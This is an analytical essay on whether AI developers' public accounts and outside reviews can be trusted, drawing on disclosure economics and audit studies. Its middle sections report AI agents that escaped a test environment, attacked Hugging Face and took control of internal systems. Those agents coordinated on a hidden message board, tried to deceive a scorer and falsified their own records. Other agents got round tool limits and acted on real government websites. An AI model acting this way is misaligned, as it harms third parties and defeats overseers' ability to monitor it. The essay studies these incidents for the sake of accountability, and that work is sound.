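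Higher scores might only have meant that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness. These fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. This result made the study famous, but it has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. The same apparent effect turned up in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

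Diners' response to the cards is still good evidence that disclosure can create an incentive, but it is now less certain how much cleaner the kitchens became.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain why such an incentive can arise in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book on laws that use disclosure to change behaviour. They describe a cycle in which people notice the information, understand it and use it in a choice they were already making. The organisation then notices that people are choosing differently, knows what would win them back, and finds it worth doing. The cycle fails if any step does.

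The Los Angeles cards met every condition. A diner saw the letter at the door, understood it at once and could walk to another restaurant. Owners could see the empty tables and learn from the inspection report what to fix. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced after the September 2001 attacks did much worse, because people did not know what to do when the level changed from yellow to orange.

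A system card fails at several of these steps. It can be very long, customers rarely see it when choosing a product, and different companies report different tests. More fundamentally, the people at risk are often not the customers, whereas a restaurant's diners are the ones who get food poisoning. Someone choosing a chatbot for office work loses almost nothing personally if the model would also help someone else build a weapon, so they might choose that model even after reading and understanding the card.

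Large buyers could complete the cycle where individuals can't. A hospital group or a government department can afford to employ someone to read the documents, and can refuse to buy until a developer fixes a problem. Employees matter too, because developers compete hard for researchers, and some researchers care about safety. Both groups need a way to compare companies, such as a common scale like the county's.

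In addition, county inspectors examined the kitchen and chose the letter grade in the window, and the restaurant's owner had no say in it. The study is therefore better evidence for publishing an outsider's findings than for publishing a company's own reasons.

### What became of the White House commitments

In 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done to meet them.

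The commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no items using the original wording. For each item, they searched for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%. The other companies averaged 41%, with Apple last at 13%.

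| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of models | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
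| Marking AI-made audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 items | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 67% | 53% |

The weakest area was the protection of model weights. The paper gives two averages for it because it scores one company, Palantir, at zero in one place and 100% in another. The next weakest was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where half of the companies scored zero. Low scores there are harder to excuse, because a reward works only if people know about it.

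The high score for marking AI-made content is misleading, since companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing covered all the dangers named in the commitment.

Wang and colleagues criticise the design of the commitments as well as the companies. The White House set up no way to monitor progress and, apart from the commitment on public reporting, did not ask companies to publish what they had done. Some companies used their own definitions to claim success. Meta, for example, said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies.

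### Openness over time

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures openness more broadly. It scores developers on 100 items covering how they build a model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025.

Much of the early rise in scores happened because developers knew they were being scored. Before the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to fill in reports, and each developer released previously unpublished information on about 17 items on average. Low scores are embarrassing, and companies could easily raise them by publishing facts they already had.

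Part of the later fall came from new items and from companies new to the index, so the three averages are not strictly comparable. Developers were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The large American developers were mostly in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but had little reason to aim for a high one.

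That is roughly what one would expect if publicity works through shame. Shame pushes the worst companies to improve, but its effect fades once they are no worse than their rivals.

### From disclosure to conduct

Both projects measure what companies publish, which can differ from what they do. A developer with excellent security would score zero for protecting its model weights if it published nothing about it, while one that ignored its own good published policy could score full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

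The scores can't show whether making the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments than that signing early prompted those companies to do more. They conclude that it is unclear whether the companies would have acted differently without the commitments.

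To find out, researchers would need a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish. Suitable measures might be the share of promised tests that a developer finishes before release, or the time it takes to fix a reported flaw. They would also need companies that did not have to explain themselves, for comparison. The effect of a duty to explain would then be

effect = (change among companies with the duty) − (change among companies without it)

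Suppose developers covered by a new disclosure law go from finishing 70% of their promised tests to 85%, while similar developers outside the law go from 68% to 78%. The first group improved by 15 points, but it would probably have improved by 10 without the law, so the law's estimated effect is five points.

Real data would be much harder to interpret. The American state laws mainly cover large developers, so the companies left for comparison are smaller and build weaker models. There are also only a dozen or so frontier developers, and one scandal or new competitor could change how they all behave at once, much as the salmonella outbreak changed hospital admissions in southern California.

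A company could run a cleaner test on itself. Large developers often adjust their filters and access rules, so one could choose half of the proposed adjustments at random and tell the staff responsible, before they decide, that their reasons will appear in the next public report. Reviewers who did not know which adjustments had been chosen would then rate how much each one raised or lowered the risk. If the explained half was clearly safer, Karnofsky would have much stronger evidence than his colleagues' remarks. The difference might understate the effect, since staff who got used to explaining some decisions could become more careful with the rest.

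The experiment would suit routine adjustments better than major model releases, which are too rare to randomise and involve far more money. Whichever method researchers used, they would need records that only the company holds, or an outsider with enough access to check those records.

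## Can outsiders tell whether a company's account is true?

A company's account can mislead readers by stating something false or by leaving something out. Omissions are usually harder to catch because readers have no statement to check. Economists have worked out the conditions under which a company will voluntarily publish bad news about itself, but AI companies meet them only some of the time.

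### When silence gives a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a seller who is free to keep quiet about a product's quality may still reveal everything. This happens if buyers can check whatever the seller publishes and treat silence as bad news.

Suppose four developers have each measured what share of dangerous requests their filters stop. The results are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and buyers pay more for a filter they believe is better. If nobody publishes a result, buyers assume that each filter stops 60%, the average. The developers at 90% and 70% can charge more if they publish, so they do. Buyers then know that a silent developer must be at 50% or 30%, so they assume 40%, and the developer at 50% publishes too. Buyers can then work out that the remaining developer is at 30%, even if it publishes nothing.

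The reasoning fails if buyers cannot check the figures. The developer at 30% can then claim 90% as easily as the developer that achieved it. Sensible buyers ignore every claim and assume 60% for everyone, so the best developer earns nothing extra for its better filter.

The pressure to publish also weakens when some companies have good reasons to stay silent. Suppose there are eight developers, two each scoring 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and one of each pair must keep its result private to protect a trade secret. Buyers can check published results but don't know which developers have a secret to protect. The developers at 90% and 70% that are free to publish do so. The other six stay silent, and their average score is about 53%. The developer at 50% with no secret benefits from staying silent, because buyers assume it scored about 53%. Redactions in a risk report create the same problem, because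 some protect real secrets and a company can hide an embarrassing result among them.

A company may also be silent because it doesn't know the bad news. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a manager can get away with hiding bad news if investors are unsure whether the manager has any news. For months, Anthropic said nothing about its models having broken into other companies' systems because it had not looked in the right place and so did not know.

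The theory also assumes that readers are suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully to a second participant or say nothing. The second participant then guessed the number. The second earned more for an accurate guess, and the first earned more for a high one. In theory, everyone with a number above 1 should report it.

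In practice, participants reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. Withholding low numbers helped them because many guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high when no number was reported. Guessers did better when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. Readers of AI companies' reports rarely get that feedback, because most of what a company leaves out never becomes public.

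### How OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in changed

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with several safeguards switched off. It described the incident in stages over the following weeks, so readers can compare its successive accounts.

| Date | Account | What it added |
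|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's first post | OpenAI's models, including an unnamed "pre-release model", were responsible |
| 28 and 29 July | Updates to the post | The unnamed model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release; the models had also used accounts on four other services; outside investigators were at work |
| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference | The trouble began in May; the models communicated through an improvised message board; they later broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure |
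| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | Staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July; how OpenAI responded and what it would change |
| 26 August | Report by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit | How many AI agents took part, how they worked together and why they joined |

In its first post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught its models attacking Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives a different impression. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and went public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

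On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about other activity inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the models had collected. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI therefore did discover suspicious activity internally, but a week after the worst of the attack, and Hugging Face helped it connect that activity to the attack.

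The update of 28 July is also ambiguous. OpenAI said it had not identified any other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. But its models had gained full administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July, and by the time of the update it had started rebuilding that cluster. OpenAI may have meant only harm to other companies, but the update did not make this clear.

The largest change concerned what OpenAI had known beforehand. The first post described the test environment as "highly isolated". According to the August report, an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert from a monitoring tool to one of the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the models had overloaded an internal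 service, responders found that the models had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company explained that the leaders handling the July problem had not understood the significance of the message board.

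OpenAI may not have known all this on 21 July, a day after it first connected its models with the attack. It called its findings preliminary and promised more details. AI executives publicly pressed for them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table, as Fortune (2026) reported. The full report came 36 days after the first post, but it is hard to tell how much the pressure mattered, since OpenAI had promised more details from the start.

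The facts emerged in an order that fits the theory of disclosure fairly well. OpenAI quickly admitted the part that another company could check. Hugging Face had its own records, in which the name of an OpenAI server had already turned up, and it published a 23-page account in late July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI took longer to disclose the missed warnings, which almost nobody outside the company could have exposed. However, the theory would not have predicted that OpenAI would disclose them at all. The company may have done so because it expected lawsuits, official questions or leaks, or because it thought other developers needed to know.

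### What the outside investigation added

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of the research prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

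Wijk and colleagues also gave a different motive from the one in OpenAI's first post, which said the agents had wanted to get the test's answers from Hugging Face. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's summary, published the same day, largely agrees. It adds that the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

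Besides stealing answers to a test, these agents tried to deceive whoever checked it and looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. The deception matters to anyone judging the danger because developers depend on such records to find out what their models have done.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents, which the outside report described in general terms. OpenAI had told each agent to solve its task in one specified way and warned that other ways would not count. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but joined in anyway.

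OpenAI's report covered much that the investigators did not examine, including the events of May, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, and the company's response. The investigators did not check OpenAI's report or see it before publication. They had agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were.

The two reports therefore give readers good evidence about what the models did, but much weaker evidence about how well OpenAI handled it. Readers have only OpenAI's word about the missed warnings and the decision to resume testing, and OpenAI itself hired the advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Its admissions are believable because they are embarrassing, but its account could still be incomplete. No independent investigator has reported who at OpenAI knew about the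 message board in May and whom they told.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the models' behaviour. The investigators found that it had, because many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. The question was fair, but the answer also makes the behaviour look less like a general fault in the models.

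The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They could not query the research prototype, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

This made it important to know whether the data were complete. On the first two visits, the investigators had records of about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 records selected by a broader search. As a result, the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report.

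They then tested the larger set against a separate source, the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had held back many records, many of the messages would have had no matching agent. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Outsiders can use this kind of check wherever two sets of records describe the same events and the company has not filtered both. In this case, though, the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board.

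The investigators could not read all the records they received, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was made by the company they were investigating and was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. For example, one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

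OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company. They paraphrased others. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after hearing OpenAI's comments. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

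METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators estimated was worth about $400,000. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

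Readers cannot tell which passages those judgement calls affected. The statement is still useful because it suggests that the report is more likely to be too gentle than too harsh. The findings on the agents' behaviour are quite unflattering, so any softening probably affected the investigators' description of OpenAI more than that of its models.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk reports

An incident leaves records that an investigator can compare. A risk report is mostly an argument about harm that has not happened, so a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, usually with material the public did not have.

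| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | What METR had beyond the public report | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low, but not negligible | The unredacted report, an internal critique, test data, written answers and interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, but found some claims overconfident |
| May 2026, on AI automating research | Risk very low | Some non-public materials | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
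| 20 October 2026, on misaligned behaviour | Risk low | The internal version of the report | Risk probably low, but the report was far from ruling out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026, on AI automating research | Risk low | The internal report and extensive other data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in three of these reviews. It disagreed more often about how well Anthropic had supported its assessment, so a reader who looked only at the conclusions would have missed most of the criticism.

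The first review went well by most standards. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic responded to a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument and let METR interview key employees. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's responses to the checklist.

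An early draft of the review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version had 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The comparison is rough, since some of the later issues were new. The main remaining disagreement was whether Opus 4 could pursue a bad aim without revealing it in its written reasoning. Anthropic thought the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought some misaligned reasoning might be almost instinctive and never appear in writing, though it considered this unlikely.

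METR also found the redactions small and reasonable. At its suggestion, Anthropic told readers more about how Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the remaining details private, and that these were the only redactions that affected its assessment.

Anthropic has revised later reports too. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. In May, METR did much the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) included an appendix on how its original and updated reviews differed, so readers can see what the exchange with Anthropic changed. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report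 did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, though this doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

The October 2026 review shows most clearly what a redaction can hide. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful member of the public would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly, even if every published sentence was true.

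In November, METR had much more access but could share less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important pieces of evidence, both those it could discuss and those it could not.

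Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate but left out something important. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy.

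Anthropic's reason for these redactions is plausible, since a company that learns how a rival speeds up its research can copy it. Readers, like the buyers, therefore don't know which developers have a secret to protect. A reviewer who has seen the redacted material can help by telling readers whether it changes the conclusion, without revealing the material itself. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was redacted.

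Readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR has less reason to play down the risk, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Hugging Face report requires less trust because it includes far more of its evidence. Cotra, who helped write it, thinks a careful reader can interpret that evidence about as well as she can.

### Bad news that Anthropic published itself

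Anthropic has also published damaging facts that outsiders would probably not have found. In its August risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its automated classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

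These admissions suggest that a company may publish bad news even when nobody can check. But the October review found that Anthropic's public version had left some bad news out.

Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins was also incomplete, apparently through an honest mistake. The company reported three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth, from January. The first search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR's request therefore helped to correct the public account before METR had published anything about it.

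In that second search, an initial scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic was using its own model to look for misconduct by its own models, much as the investigators at OpenAI had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. The search did find the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins changed as well. The test instructions told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. According to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later retreated from the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei,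 accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

The September assessment described the models' actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. Researchers edited one record to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model still attacked them. Anthropic published that record so that others could build on its analysis, which gives outsiders a chance to test the company's interpretation.

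A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

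Few outsiders could have connected these actions with Anthropic, so its disclosure is good evidence that a company will sometimes report itself. Its motives may have been mixed, because it had already notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, and the story might have come out anyway once that many officials knew. But Anthropic also published cases that it had searched for and found itself, and that did not involve the government.

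The disclosure was less useful for checking Anthropic's account. Anthropic did not name the organisations and withheld some detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but without the names, readers could not ask the organisations whether the impact had really been minimal.

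## Who chooses, pays and limits the reviewer?

METR saw much more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did, but only because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic decided what to redact. OpenAI also limited what the Hugging Face investigators could examine and publish. Even an honest reviewer in this position may have a reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes the findings can invite someone else next time. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters comes from factories in western India.

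### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit a plant in three different seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

The court that set up the system tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, hardly anyone trusted the audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought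 the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other half, they made four changes over two years:

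- The researchers picked an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

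Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. When the researchers had the colleges repeat some of these readings, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 6% under the new system.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come only from giving the work to more honest firms.

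The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, a modest fall compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

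The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped separately. They also thought the changes reinforced one another. Without re-checks, for example, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and re-checks would achieve less if plants could still seek out auditors known to be lenient.

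The Gujarat researchers warned that their results might not apply to other industries or countries, but the underlying problem is not unique to Gujarat. They cited a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies disagreed more about a company when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could use it to pay evaluators. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-2 audit, the second of their four levels, costs $1 million or more, so auditing six companies once a year would cost at least $6 million.

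But today's AI evaluators depend on developers more for access than for fees. METR normally accepts no payment from the companies it reviews, but it can't do the work without access, which only the companies can give. A central fund would not help an evaluator if every developer refused it access. Developers would also have to accept evaluators they had not chosen, as the plants in Gujarat did.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier models. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and any of them could take the same measurements. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model, and they tend to specialise, for example in biological risks or in deception by AI models. After excluding evaluators that have close ties to the developer or lack the right expertise, an independent body might have only one candidate left. The body could still choose the evaluator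 itself, which would remove the evaluator's incentive to please the developer, though perhaps not its incentive to please other developers who might hire it for different work.

Re-checking would work for some of an evaluator's findings. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, or read a random fifth of the records the evaluator had searched for misbehaviour. But the engineers in Gujarat were measuring physical quantities with standard equipment, whereas Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. Two teams could both do competent work and still disagree about that risk.

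An accuracy bonus for evaluators could do harm if accuracy were judged by agreement with a second team, because each team would have a reason to give the answer it expected from the other. It would be safer to base the bonus on complete records and test results that others can reproduce, and not on the evaluators' overall judgement of the risk.

### A law that leaves the choice to employers

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or classifies job applicants. Since July 2023, employers who use such software have needed an independent auditor to test it for bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor can't have helped develop the software or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

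The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the software.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

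The other employers may not have broken the law. It applies only when software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, a condition the city's rules define narrowly. An employer can decide that the law doesn't apply because its managers give enough weight to other things, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer uses no such software, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is breaking the law. An employer with a poor impact ratio has a particular reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because publishing the ratio could help applicants sue for discrimination.

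The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. City officials also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

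State laws on frontier AI avoid part of this problem by basing a developer's heaviest duties on its revenue, which officials can verify more easily than how much a hiring manager relied on a score. But some requirements for outside review, such as the automatic one in Anthropic's policy, still depend on the company's judgement.

### The offer to let evaluators in

In September 2026, as alarm grew over the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer host a team of outside evaluators with ongoing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and compared the evaluators to the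 supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Six days later, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a coalition of evaluators that includes METR and AVERI. The signatories set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. Developers should not own them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings.
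2. Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the board. Developers should be able to redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
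5. They should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Several signatories run organisations that could do this work, so they would benefit from better access and secure funding. But most of the conditions address weaknesses that have already appeared in outside reviews of AI companies.

### What the companies have agreed to

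Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the signatories published their letter. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

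Accenture is a large firm and does not depend on Anthropic for its survival, but in December 2025 the two formed a joint group to help corporate clients adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt the models it will evaluate, which seems hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition.

METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has started giving a METR team employee-like access. It also names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal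 AI Tools* (2026).

The right to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect. The assessment still raised concern about how close AI companies were to automating their own research, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

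OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

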